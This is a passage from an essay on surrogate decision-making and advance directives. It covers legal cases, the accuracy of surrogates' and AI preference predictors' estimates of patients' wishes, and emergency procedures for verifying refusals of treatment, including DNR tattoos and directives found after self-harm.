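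Alicea sued, and the defendants claimed immunity. Georgia law protects doctors who rely in good faith on an agent's decision. It also protects a doctor who is unwilling to follow the decision, if he promptly tells the agent and cooperates in a transfer to someone who will. Justice Nahmias (2016), in *Doctors Hospital of Augusta et al. v. Alicea, Administratrix*, held for the Georgia Supreme Court that a doctor who makes the decision himself has neither protection, even if his choice matches what the agent would have wanted. At that stage the court had to read the evidence in Alicea's favour, and it did not find anyone liable. Georgia Health News reports that the parties settled without a trial.

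### What to record about a surrogate

The Augusta hospital had nearly all the information it needed, but Catalano had not read the progress notes that contained the instruction to call first. A records system should hold at least the following.

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Full name and relationship to the patient | Staff need to know they are speaking to the right person |
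| Source of authority | Agent, under a document signed in 2019, with a link to the scan | An agent, a guardian and a default relative can have different powers |
| Limits | May decide about life support, but may not depart from a written refusal | The patient or the law may have reserved some decisions |
| Start and end | Begins when the patient loses capacity; not revoked as of the last check | An appointment can lapse, and a patient can regain capacity |
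| How to reach them | Mobile, home and work numbers, and an alternate agent | One unanswered call does not make a surrogate unavailable |
| Standing instructions | Call before intubation | Staff must see the instruction when they are about to act |
| Attempts to reach them | Time, number and result of each call | It shows whether staff made a reasonable effort |

A hospital could attach the standing instruction to the intubation order so that anyone who opens the order sees the agent's phone number. Staff should never enter "Son, emergency contact" in the field for the source of authority.

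### How well surrogates predict

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) gives the most cited estimate of how often surrogates correctly predict patients' choices. It reviewed 16 studies in which patients made choices in hypothetical scenarios and surrogates predicted them. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of studies about dementia and similar conditions, found a median accuracy of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%.

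These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often a simple guess would be right. If two-thirds of patients want a treatment, guessing "yes" for every patient is right two-thirds of the time.

Relatives are also overconfident. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 people over 50 in Switzerland about their partners' end-of-life wishes and compared their answers with the partners' own. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% answered correctly. On three questions about medical treatment, participants averaged 1.9 correct answers, yet more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

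Evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict a patient's preferences more accurately after discussing them with the patient. One small 1994 study in the dementia review linked earlier discussion with considerably better predictions. Meier and colleagues cite later work in which discussion made surrogates less likely to answer "don't know" without clearly making them more accurate.

A surrogate's own values also affect the answer they give. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (2024) summarises an experiment in which 1,466 people read about an incapacitated 85-year-old and said what the patient's spouse should choose. The table shows how many recommended life-extending care when the patient had left no instructions.

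| What respondents wanted for themselves | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 11% | 49% |
| Life-extending care | 51% | 92% |

In October 2026, some of the same researchers published a larger study of nearly 6,000 respondents. According to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), respondents who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves were again more likely to recommend it. Overall, 21.5% endorsed it for a patient with dementia and 39.8% for one with normal cognition.

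People deciding for a stranger who left no instructions have little to go on but their own preferences, so consulting them isn't unreasonable. It is more troubling that, even when a patient's written directive asked for life-sustaining treatment, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia. The respondents were members of the public judging short descriptions that did not mention the chance of survival, so real relatives may do better. A doctor can also help by asking a son, "What would your mother say?" rather than "What would you like us to do?"

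### How a preference predictor would work

Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the first detailed proposal for a preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would ask a large number of people about their age, sex, education, religion, health, attitudes and experience of illness, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. They would then fit a statistical model relating these characteristics to the choices. When a patient lost capacity, staff would enter her characteristics, and the model would estimate how likely she was to want a given treatment.

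Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the estimate of a patient's preferences. It could be an aid to discussion, a "weak default" that stands unless the surrogate objects, or a "strong default" that the surrogate can override only with a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version built on a large language model. It could draw on several kinds of material:

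- the patient's emails, social media posts and other writing, and the treatment decisions in her health record
- her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments
- her choices in games or experiments that make her trade one good against another
- what relatives say she would want
- survey data from the wider population

Developers would fine-tune a general language model by training it further on this material. They could give medical records more influence than, say, shopping history by repeating them more often in training. The model would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how strongly and with what certainty. It would also estimate how she would want others to make the decision, such as how much say to give her family.

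Earp and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about tube feeding. The survey-based predictor might indicate that most women like her would not want tube feeding to continue, while the personalised one might predict from her own writing that she would.

Nobody can check a prediction about a patient who will never regain capacity. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a 2026 reply to critics by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, recommends testing predictors on people who can still answer. Researchers would ask each person what she would want in a set of scenarios, then compare her answers with the software's and her relatives' predictions. They could also study people who are about to lose capacity, using only earlier data to predict the preferences they state shortly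 before losing it. Patients who recover can comment on the prediction, although the illness may have changed their views.

### Predicting who wants CPR

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, ran a test of this kind with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. They trained one model on demographics, one on information a hospital record would probably contain, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. Each model predicted whether someone would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the best result was 70.6%.

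In the smaller group of 667 from the same long-running survey, 63.3% wanted CPR. If the share was similar among the 1,811, a program that answered "yes" for everybody would have been right about 63% of the time, only about seven points below the best model. Partners in the survey could also answer "don't know", and a comparison that counts this as a mistake favours software that always gives an answer.

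Predictors with the same accuracy can also make very different mistakes. In this invented example, a predictor is right about 700 of 1,000 people, 650 of whom want CPR.

| | Wants CPR | Does not want CPR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to want it | 550 | 200 | 750 |
| Predicted to refuse it | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 people this program predicts will refuse CPR, 100 want it, so a predicted refusal is wrong 40% of the time. The program also misses 200 of the 350 people who would refuse. A hospital needs these numbers separately for each treatment about which it wants to predict preferences. It should also check that about nine in ten of the patients given a 90% chance of wanting CPR do want it, and that other predicted probabilities are similarly accurate.

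Survey answers can rest on a misunderstanding. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found that only 9.3% of older adults in Switzerland correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of leaving hospital alive after out-of-hospital CPR. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to say they would not want CPR. A model trained on such answers would predict what people want when they overestimate the benefit of CPR. It could predict their answers accurately and still recommend CPR that many of them would decline after talking with a doctor.

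Language models have predicted people's choices with uneven accuracy in tests. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted patients' choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy after seeing some of their other choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In a consumer-choice test in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), language models imitating particular people predicted fewer than 60% of those people's choices. Newer models may do better, but they would still have little evidence about a patient who had never discussed the treatment.

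### The argument for prediction

The case for using a predictor depends on a few claims:

1. If a patient cannot decide and has left no applicable instruction, her treatment should match what she would have chosen.
2. Surrogates often misjudge what that is.
3. An algorithm can judge it at least as well.
4. People deciding for her should therefore take its estimate into account.

The claim about matching her choice is open to doubt because some people care more about who decides. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 73.1% of the older patients interviewed would rather leave a decision about life-sustaining measures to someone else, and they named doctors and relatives equally often. A woman who wants her daughter to decide, whatever the daughter chooses, may not want an algorithm to second-guess the daughter's decision. Earp and colleagues would have the software also predict who she would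 want to decide, but it would be simpler to ask her while she can answer.

Many people like the idea of a predictor. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, cite a survey by Wendler's group in which 78.9% of 1,169 respondents would want one used if a car accident left them unable to decide. People can welcome a predictor as an additional source of information and still want a relative to have the final say. Howard and colleagues, in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for someone else. Of these, 21 supported the idea but thought surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

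Critics also doubt that the predictors would be accurate enough to justify their cost. Earp and colleagues reply that even a predictor no better than relatives would work faster, could use more recent information than an old directive contains, and would help patients who have no surrogate. They add that companies will develop software that simulates individuals anyway, for other purposes. That last point is the weakest, because a hospital would still have to pay to collect the medical data, protect it and test the predictions on its own patients. The argument about patients without surrogates is much stronger, because strangers who know nothing about their values may otherwise decide for them.

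### A correct guess is not the patient's decision

Funer and Hempeler would rank a directive above a predictor's output even if the predictor were always right, for a reason they take from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. A directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary", meaning that the patient makes a decision by signing it, much as someone who signs a will disposes of her property. A prediction only describes the decision the patient would probably have made.

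Other critics add that respecting a patient requires understanding her reasons. Starke and Ralf Jox made this objection to the personalised predictor before they helped to build the Swiss prototype. Earp and colleagues answer that it is useful to know whether a grandfather in a coma would want treatment, even if nobody knows why. They also point out that relatives only guess at his reasons, and not very well.

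Once a patient has lost capacity without leaving instructions, nobody can obtain her decision, so it matters how accurately others estimate it. But Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and a relative does more than estimate her wishes. He may have authority from the patient or the law, which an algorithm lacks however accurate it is. He can also question the doctors, notice that the situation has changed and answer for what he decides.

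### Groups and individuals

If a woman's age, religion and education make her 80% likely to want a ventilator, she may still be among the 20% who would not want one. Predictions based on averages can serve a minority very badly. For example, most patients accept a blood transfusion, but a Jehovah's Witness may firmly refuse one. The personalised predictor is meant to solve this problem by using the patient's own words.

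*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues against fine-tuning a model on a patient's own writing to predict her preferences. If her emails and records contain relevant statements, people can read them without a model. If they don't, the model relies on patterns from its general training data, which describe other people. The result is worse than an openly statistical estimate because it sounds personal. Fine-tuning also discards context, such as whether a remark about "pulling the plug" was a joke to a friend fifteen years ago.

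The choice is less stark than Marchegiani suggests. Somebody might leave two hundred remarks about independence, pain and hospitals, none of them decisive, and a model could in principle combine them better than a tired relative. But nobody at the bedside could check how the model combined them. Earp and colleagues suggest that the model could give reasons, such as an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. The family should see the email itself if it exists, and they need to know if the model invented it.

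Marchegiani proposes a retrieval program that would search the patient's digital records and quote relevant statements with their date, source and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The surrogate and clinicians would interpret them. This seems the better design for most hospitals. A search can still miss statements or return a misleading selection, so the program should also list the sources it searched.

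Either design would require access to private messages. Earp and colleagues would ideally get the patient's permission in advance and could run the model on a local computer, so that no data leaves the building. Critics also object that people perform for an audience on social media. Defenders reply that people do the same in planning conversations with doctors and relatives. That is true, but in those conversations someone can ask a follow-up question about treatment.

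### Race and past orders

*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have DNR orders, and attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on past orders could learn this pattern and predict that a Black patient wants CPR partly because of her race. If she would have refused CPR, that prediction makes her more likely to receive it. The same pattern could make a white patient who wants CPR less likely to receive it.

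Removing race from the data does not rule out bias, because postcode and insurance can stand in for race. If groups do differ in what they want, a model without that information may also be less accurate for the smaller group. Surrogates in Howard and colleagues' study worried that predictors might be biased against minorities and that hospitals might use them to deny expensive care.

Rid and Wendler's design avoids part of the problem because it asks people what they want instead of inferring it from their orders. This matters because 44% of the DNR orders in the Erie interviews conflicted with patients' wishes. Still, a patient who distrusts doctors may respond to a survey by asking for every treatment because she expects to receive too little. A hospital should therefore report each kind of error separately for each group, and it should not use a predictor for patients from groups on which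 it has not been tested.

### Deferring to the machine

A frightened son who sees "82% likely to refuse" may accept the number and stop thinking about what his mother would want. Defenders of these predictors hope the estimate will relieve surrogates by making them feel less alone with the decision. But a surrogate may feel less responsible because he has let the software decide, which makes the relief hard to separate from the danger.

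Earp and colleagues say that a predictor should ideally not be used in isolation, but the order also matters. Staff should ask the son what his mother said and valued, and record his answer, before anyone shows him a prediction. The screen could then show that about 70 in 100 people with similar answers would want the treatment. The system should not imitate the mother, because a convincing imitation would make a guess feel like a message from her. A trial should test whether these precautions work. It could compare surrogates' decisions with and without the prediction, and include some predictions known to be wrong.

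### Helping people state their wishes

Funer and Hempeler would put more effort into advance care planning, in which people discuss future treatment and record what they want. They concede that earlier programmes have a mixed record, with low uptake, shallow discussion and poor timing, but software could help with each of these problems. *Older patients and intensive care* gives an idea of the need, since 35.7% of those interviewed had never thought about life-sustaining measures. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores using AI agents in advance care planning.

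A useful program would explain what CPR involves and how often it works before asking whether the person wants it. If she wrote "no ventilator", it would ask whether she would also refuse one for a few days during treatable pneumonia or overnight after surgery. It could also ask whether her agent may depart from her instructions. A doctor would still need to check that she understood, and legal requirements for signatures and witnesses would still apply.

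The predictor might be most useful at this stage. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion from two of their critics, Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, that it could fill in a draft directive for the person to correct while she has capacity. Her corrections would also test the predictions at no risk to her. People might accept a draft out of politeness or fatigue, so the program should ask for her own answer to the most serious questions before showing its prediction. No part of the draft should count until she has reviewed and signed it.

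### Where a prediction ranks

Some of the sources that clinicians consult have authority to settle a decision, while others only inform the person who has it.

| Source | Role |
|---|---|
| The patient, if she has capacity now | Decides |
| A valid and applicable refusal | Decides, subject to any power the law gives her agent to depart from it |
| An agent, guardian or default relative, within their limits | Decides, using the evidence below |
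| What the patient has said, valued and chosen before | Strong or weak evidence, depending on how closely it fits |
| A prediction from a tested algorithm | Weak evidence when little else is known |
| Best interests | The standard to apply when the evidence runs out |

A directive binds doctors because the patient had the right to decide and used it, not because it is the most accurate forecast of her wishes. If only about 70% of preferences are stable, a predictor that was right 80% of the time would match more patients' current wishes than their old directives would. But if doctors could override a directive with a forecast, a patient could never settle anything in advance, since a later model might always predict something different. A conflict between a prediction and a directive is at most a reason to ask the patient's family whether she changed her mind.

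A prediction also cannot count as consent. If 95% of patients agree to an appendix operation, a surgeon still has to ask the next one. A person with authority has to give consent, and a high probability that she would give it does not mean that she has. The Georgia court reasoned similarly that Catalano could not claim to have relied on Alicea's decision merely because his own might have matched it. If nobody with authority can decide in time, doctors have to rely on the emergency exception, and a predicted refusal is too unreliable to justify withholding a ventilator.

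For an unrepresented patient who has left no instructions, a prediction may be the only information about her likely wishes, and whoever has legal authority to decide could reasonably consider it. The woman with pneumonia, however, has a signed refusal and a son who can describe her views. Her doctors should read the document and telephone him, and the software should not display a prediction while they do.

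## What a system should do in an emergency

The doctors treating the woman with pneumonia have a signed refusal to read and a son to telephone, but she may need the ventilator in less than an hour. They need to know whose decision counts, what they may do while they are still checking, and when that permission ends. In *When advance directives clash with family consent*, Luo, Cho and Cho (2026) answer these questions with a procedure for clinicians in China and South Korea. The procedure relies on fields in the electronic record that software could fill in, check or display, though it involves no AI itself.

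### The order of authority

A patient who can decide for herself always comes first. If she can't, staff look for a decision in this order:

1. a verified directive that applies to the situation and that she has not revoked
2. a proxy she appointed
3. her relatives, by default

Relatives can supply facts about a verified directive but cannot veto it. A clear directive also takes precedence over the appointed proxy's decision, which is a stricter rule than the law in Georgia.

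What counts as a verified directive depends on the place. In South Korea, staff need a match in the national register. In Shenzhen, a clear written or recorded instruction counts once someone has noted it in the medical record. In parts of China without such a local rule, a directive is only strong evidence of the patient's wishes, and staff must consult an ethics committee or similar service before they withdraw treatment in a serious dispute. Software that labelled every signed directive "binding" would be wrong in those places.

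### Treating before anyone has verified the refusal

Luo and colleagues allow an "emergency override", a short period of treatment that keeps the patient alive while staff check a possible refusal. All of these conditions must hold:

- The patient is so unstable that delay would probably cause death or irreversible harm.
- Staff have no directive or order at hand that they can verify immediately and that clearly applies.
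- The treatment is necessary and reasonably reversible, so that it creates time for checking.

The override ends when the patient is stable, or sooner if staff verify a refusal and find that it applies. Staff must then follow whoever has authority under the list above. They must also record why they used the override, how long it lasted and what they did afterwards.

The verification condition alone would give doctors an incentive not to look for a directive, because a doctor who never opens the chart has no directive at hand. The procedure therefore adds a duty to search for one.

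| Task | Who does it | Deadline in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Search the record for a directive | Senior doctor | 30 to 60 minutes after the patient is stable |
| Query the register | Nurse or clerk | During the same search |
| Ask the family | Doctor or nurse | During the same search |
| Check any document found | Nurse or doctor | As soon as it turns up |
| Consult the ethics service | Any member of the team | When there is conflict or ambiguity |

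On wards and in intensive care, staff must finish the search for an advance directive within two hours of admission. The directive's status stays "unknown" until someone verifies it, so a missed search is visible. If the register is down, staff record the failure and carry on with the other steps. If they miss the deadline, they must still finish the search.

The deadlines are targets the researchers chose, not measured times. In the emergency department, they are counted from when the patient is stable, and by then the woman with pneumonia may already be on the ventilator. Waiting made sense when someone had to search paper files by hand, but software could search her chart while the ambulance is still on its way.

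The two sides in *Pindo Mulla*, a case before the European Court of Human Rights, disagreed about how much time doctors had to check the patient's wishes. Her lawyers said that about four hours passed between the arrangements for her transfer and the start of surgery, which was ample time to consult her or the register. The Spanish government replied that doctors had only a few minutes to assess her once she arrived. A hospital should count the available time from when it learns that a patient is coming.

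### A test on paper

There is little evidence that the procedure works. Luo and colleagues found 47 published conflicts and built 12 scenarios from them. Two team members, one with legal expertise and one with clinical experience, worked through the scenarios separately and reached the same result in 10 of the 12. They disagreed about whether refusing "mechanical ventilation" rules out brief use of a ventilator after surgery, and whether "no prolonged suffering" rules out a feeding tube. They then added a three-question checklist on whether a directive applies, repeated the same 12 scenarios and agreed on all of them.

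The 100% agreement is unsurprising, since the people who reached it had just rewritten the rules to settle their own disagreements. It doesn't show that anyone else would agree, or that the answers were right. Only two of the scenarios used the emergency override. Nine required an ethics consultation, which many hospitals would struggle to arrange at night, and Luo and colleagues suggest using a small on-call team instead of a full committee. No clinician has used the procedure on a patient, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

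### An 80-year-old who refused ventilation

The worked example is an 80-year-old man with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, who arrives at an emergency department needing a breathing tube.

| Minutes after arrival | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Staff begin to stabilise him, with his family at the bedside |
| 20 | Staff start the formal search and ask the family, who refuse intubation |
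| 25 | A search of the record turns up a written directive among his cardiology notes |
| 30 | Staff verify it: he signed it before a witness and refused ventilation "under any circumstances" |
| 45 | A doctor writes an order not to intubate |

The timeline omits the most important fact, whether anyone intubated him in the first half hour. Stabilising a man who arrives needing a tube could well mean inserting one. If staff did, an order not to intubate came too late, and he needed an order to remove the tube and treat his breathlessness. If they did not, they presumably kept him alive with oxygen or a mask. Any hospital that adopts the procedure should state whether stabilising a patient includes intubation.

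The example is also easier than the researchers suggest. They describe staff as honouring the patient's wishes "despite family objection", but his family and his directive agree. It does show why the search for a directive should start on arrival. His turned up within five minutes once the search began, so an earlier search might have put it in front of the doctor before anyone prepared to intubate him.

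### When the refusal turns up afterwards

Sometimes staff learn of a refusal only after the treatment has worked. In *Die palliative Extubation nach ROSC im Rettungsdienst*, Volberg, Politt and colleagues (2025) advise German emergency doctors on whether to remove a breathing tube from a patient they have just resuscitated. In Germany, doctors must follow a written directive that clearly covers the situation.

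In one case, a man with advanced Alzheimer's disease choked and his heart stopped. The ambulance team restarted it. His daughter then told them that he would not have wanted resuscitation, and the family produced a valid directive. The emergency doctor consulted a senior colleague, talked with the family and took out the tube. The man died with his relatives beside him, 93 minutes after the emergency call.

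In another case, a crew had restarted the heart of a 91-year-old man when a neighbour arrived with his directive refusing resuscitation. By then his heart was beating steadily without drugs, so they took him to hospital. On the way, they phoned his son, who held his power of attorney and confirmed the refusal. The hospital cancelled a planned heart procedure and changed to comfort care when the son arrived, and the man died shortly after midnight.

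Both decisions seem defensible. The man with Alzheimer's disease depended on a ventilator and drugs, and continuing them would have prolonged the resuscitation he had refused. The 91-year-old's circulation no longer needed drugs, and refusing resuscitation does not mean refusing to go to hospital.

Volberg and colleagues also cite Australian research in which staff explained why they had taken resuscitated patients with DNR orders to hospital. The most common reason was that the heart had restarted, but a successful resuscitation doesn't show that the patient wanted it.

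### The case for treating while in doubt

Starting treatment can be right even when the patient has probably refused it. The reasoning adapts a model by Pauker and Kassirer, which *The threshold model revisited* explains. In the original, a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease should treat if its probability is above the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. Here the doctor is unsure whether the patient has refused, and should treat if the probability of a refusal is *below* a threshold.

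Let *p* be the probability that a valid, applicable refusal exists, *D* the harm of wrongly withholding treatment, and *U* the harm of unwanted treatment. Treating does harm only if there is a refusal, so its expected harm is *pU*. Withholding does harm only if there is none, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*D*. Treating is better when

*pU* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* < *D* ÷ (*D* + *U*)

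Suppose the woman's doctors put *D* at 100 and the harm of a few hours of unwanted ventilation at 25 (both numbers are invented). The threshold is 100 ÷ 125, or 80%. If they think it 60% likely that her refusal still stands and covers treatable pneumonia, the expected harm is 0.6 × 25 = 15 if they ventilate and 0.4 × 100 = 40 if they don't. They should ventilate, even though her refusal probably applies.

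Suppose her son says on the phone that she repeated her refusal last month and had pneumonia in mind. If that raises *p* to 95%, ventilating has an expected harm of about 24 and withholding 5, so they should not intubate.

An override should be short because several weeks of unwanted ventilation are much worse than a few hours. If *U* for several weeks is 150, the threshold drops to 40%, and the 60% estimate that justified starting the ventilator no longer justifies continuing it for weeks.

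Nobody can measure these harms precisely, so the formula is more useful for checking an argument than for producing an answer. *U* should reflect how bad the treatment would be for this patient, not how bad her doctor thinks it is. Her chance of recovery belongs in *D* but not in *p*. The formula also compares only two options, and her doctors may have a third, which is to keep her on oxygen for another ten minutes while they make a phone call.

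### Why a verified refusal ends the calculation

A doctor who thinks unwanted ventilation is almost harmless might set *U* at 1, which makes the threshold 99%. Some doubt nearly always remains, so this doctor would override nearly every refusal while appearing to reason carefully.

Once a clinician has verified that the refusal is valid and applies, the weighing should stop, whatever the numbers. The patient already compared dying with being treated when she refused, and that comparison was hers to make. *D* measures the harm of withholding treatment from someone who has not refused it, so using it after verification would mean remaking her decision according to the doctor's values.

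For this to work, verification has to mean answering the fixed legal questions about validity and applicability. If it meant reaching a required level of confidence, a doctor could keep raising that requirement.

### Tattoos

In 2017 paramedics brought an unconscious 70-year-old man to a Miami hospital with breathing problems, a high blood alcohol level and no identification. He had "Do Not Resuscitate" tattooed across his chest, with what looked like his signature. According to Medical Xpress' *US man's tattoo leaves doctors with life-or-death dilemma* (2017), his doctors at first decided not to honour it, on the principle of "not choosing an irreversible path when faced with uncertainty". TheBlaze's *Tattoo with end-of-life instructions leaves ER doctors with more questions than answers* (2017) reports that they gave him antibiotics, fluids and breathing support through a mask while staff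 looked for relatives and a written order.

They had reason to be cautious. *DNR Tattoos* (Cooper and Aronowitz, 2012) had described a 59-year-old man who had "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest but wanted CPR. He had gotten the tattoo years earlier as the forfeit for losing a drunken poker game with other hospital workers. When someone suggested removing it, he declined because he didn't think anyone would take it seriously.

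The Miami hospital's ethics consultants advised honouring the tattoo. According to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *‘Do Not Resuscitate’ Tattoo Raises Ethical Issues*, a doctor wrote a DNR order, and social workers then obtained the man's official Florida DNR form, which matched the tattoo. He died the next day. Kenneth Goodman, the ethicist on the case, told WHYY in *When a tattoo means life or death. Literally* that the man had presumably seen the words whenever he looked in a mirror. Goodman thought this made the tattoo better evidence of a current wish than a form the man might have signed and forgotten.

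*Do Not Resuscitate Tattoos* (2018), in the emergency medicine magazine ACEP Now, disagrees. It objects that the tattoo had no witness, did not specify which treatments the patient refused, and gave no sign that he knew what the phrase meant. It cites research in which only about half of emergency patients knew. It advises treating first and scaling back when more is known. European resuscitation guidelines, which Volberg and colleagues summarise, similarly warn against accepting a tattoo as legally valid straight away unless local law does so.

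Under the Chinese and Korean procedure, a tattoo would be a good reason to search, and a mask and fluids are reversible enough to allow in the meantime. CPR is harder because it can't wait for a search. If the man's heart had stopped in his first few minutes in hospital, the team would have had good reason to start. Once the ethicists had weighed the full wording and the signature, the case for withholding CPR was much stronger. The Florida form confirmed their judgement, but it arrived after the doctors had written the order, so they had taken a risk and been lucky. Software that recorded any such tattoo as a DNR order would have recorded this man's wishes correctly but not the poker player's.

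He had no identification, so even a faster search of a register would not have helped until someone knew his name.

### Doubts that fit every patient

In *More on an Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo*, Blumenthal, Beamer and colleagues (2018) sharply criticize the first decision in Miami. They object that treating someone because "he might have changed his mind" debases every advance directive, since anyone who has signed one might have changed their mind. In *Pindo Mulla*, the Spanish government argued for a very high standard of proof, partly because some patients drop a refusal when they face death. Pindo Mulla's lawyers answered that if general doubts were enough to override a refusal, doctors would make the decision instead of patients.

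Blumenthal and colleagues are right about that argument, but that doesn't mean doctors should ignore every doubt. A doubt should count only if it rests on a fact about this patient, such as a friend's report that she changed her mind in March. The general observation that people change their minds is not enough. The European guidelines set a similar standard for disregarding a directive, asking for convincing evidence that the patient has changed her mind or did not understand what she completed.

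A hospital could build this into the override. Before or just after using it, the doctor would enter the fact that raised the doubt, the person or document that could settle it, and a time for deciding. The entry must not delay treatment, so a few dictated words would do. Reviewers could then count how often each department records doubt. A department that doubted most refusals but almost never doubted a request for full treatment would probably be looking for reasons to treat.

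### A directive found after suspected self-harm

A suspected suicide attempt gives staff a specific reason to doubt a directive, because the patient may have written it as part of the attempt. Nowland, Steeg and colleagues (2019), in *Management of patients with an advance decision and suicidal behaviour*, found 15 articles on the problem, but these articles covered only six real cases. In one case, doctors treated the patient despite the refusal, and the patient survived and regretted the attempt. Four of the other patients died, and the articles do not report what happened to the sixth.

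Where clinicians disagreed, emergency doctors tended to think the directive bound them, while psychiatrists saw the attempt as a symptom of an illness they could treat. The survivor's regret supports the psychiatrists' view, but we can't know whether the patients who died would have felt the same. The six cases are also probably not typical, since they were published because someone thought they were worth reporting.

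Whether a written refusal should decide treatment depends on the details of the case. A 26-year-old woman had written her refusal only three days earlier, which would ordinarily be a strong reason to doubt it. But she was conscious in hospital and still refusing, and her doctors judged that she had capacity, so they acted on what she told them and not on the letter. A 52-year-old arrived in a coma with a directive, written two years earlier, about treatment in a terminal condition. The patient was not terminally ill, but staff followed the directive after an ethics consultation and with the family's agreement. On those facts the directive does not seem to have applied, and treatment would have been more faithful to what the patient wrote.

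Older people who attempt suicide may also have had a DNR order for years. Tran, Chen and Korah (2021), in *Attempted Suicides in the Elderly With Existing DNRs*, describe a couple, both with DNR orders, who attempted suicide together. An order that predates the crisis is less likely to be part of it, but it still covers only CPR.

The override suits these cases well because doctors can treat while someone finds out when the patient wrote the directive, whether she had capacity then, and whether she meant it to cover an injury like this. The suspicion alone does not answer those questions. Aliyev, Vokoun and Lukas (2025), in *A pragmatic and ethical guide for addressing life‐sustaining treatments*, stress that suicidal thoughts do not automatically remove capacity, but they do not address DNR orders that predate an attempt.

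Aliyev and colleagues also criticise records systems that require a doctor to choose "full code" or "DNR" before a patient can be admitted. They propose letting the doctor postpone the entry while the patient's capacity is uncertain. The same option would help with a disputed directive. Software could mark the directive "under review" and name the reviewer, but it should not mark it invalid just because a triage note mentions self-harm.

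### A family that contradicts a clear document

Luo and colleagues give a better example of family conflict than the case of the man with COPD. A 75-year-old man with metastatic cancer is in intensive care in South Korea and cannot decide for himself. The national register holds his refusal of chemotherapy. His adult children, who had not known about it, demand the best available treatment. Staff record the children's objection and ask the ethics service to mediate, then write orders for comfort care in line with the directive.

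A match in the register would not always be enough to justify withholding treatment. According to *Forgoing life-sustaining treatment*, Korean law allows decisions about life-sustaining treatment to take effect only at the very end of a disease, so a registered refusal of a ventilator might not apply to a treatable pneumonia. In China, the procedure would also have to change established habits. *Limiting life-sustaining treatment for very old ICU patients* describes Chinese practice, in which families sometimes decide against the patient's wishes and treatment continues when relatives seriously disagree.

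Staff need to listen for whether an objection contains evidence about the patient. "She told me in March that she'd accept a ventilator" does, and it could show that she revoked her refusal. "We can't manage without her" deserves a kind answer and time with the ethics team, but it does not affect whether the refusal is valid. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction. A summary such as "family disputes directive" would obscure it, so the record should quote the relative. It should also include when the conversation took place and who else heard it, since a son who badly wants his mother to live may misremember what she said.

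An appointed agent is harder to refuse than other relatives. In *Patients' Advance Care Planning Sometimes Is Disregarded* (Kusterbeck, 2024), the ethicist Joanna Smolenski explains that American hospitals have difficulty overriding an agent who demands treatment and may need a court order to do so. There is rarely time to get one in an emergency, so the patient is likely to receive the treatment. Smolenski advises patients to choose an agent who will carry out their instructions even when doing so is painful.

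### Blood

Blood transfusion is hard to reconcile with the condition that the treatment be reasonably reversible. Doctors can't undo a transfusion the way they can remove a breathing tube, though removing the tube doesn't undo the hours it was in place. If applied strictly, the condition would stop doctors from giving blood to any unconscious stranger who was bleeding to death.

The condition makes more sense if it applies only when there is some sign of a refusal. If there is none, doctors can transfuse under the ordinary emergency exception. If they find a card refusing blood, they should start with whatever the card allows, such as other fluids and surgery to stop the bleeding, and meanwhile verify the card.

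When that time runs out, the threshold formula and the law can lead to different decisions. A devout Jehovah's Witness may think a forced transfusion worse than death. If *D* is 100 and *U* is 300, the threshold is 25%, so a card only 60% likely to be valid would be enough to justify withholding blood. Under the European Court's rule in *Pindo Mulla*, however, doctors may save the patient's life if reasonable doubt remains after reasonable efforts to resolve it. This rule spares doctors from quantifying a patient's faith, but patients whose sincere refusals are hard to prove may be treated against their wishes.

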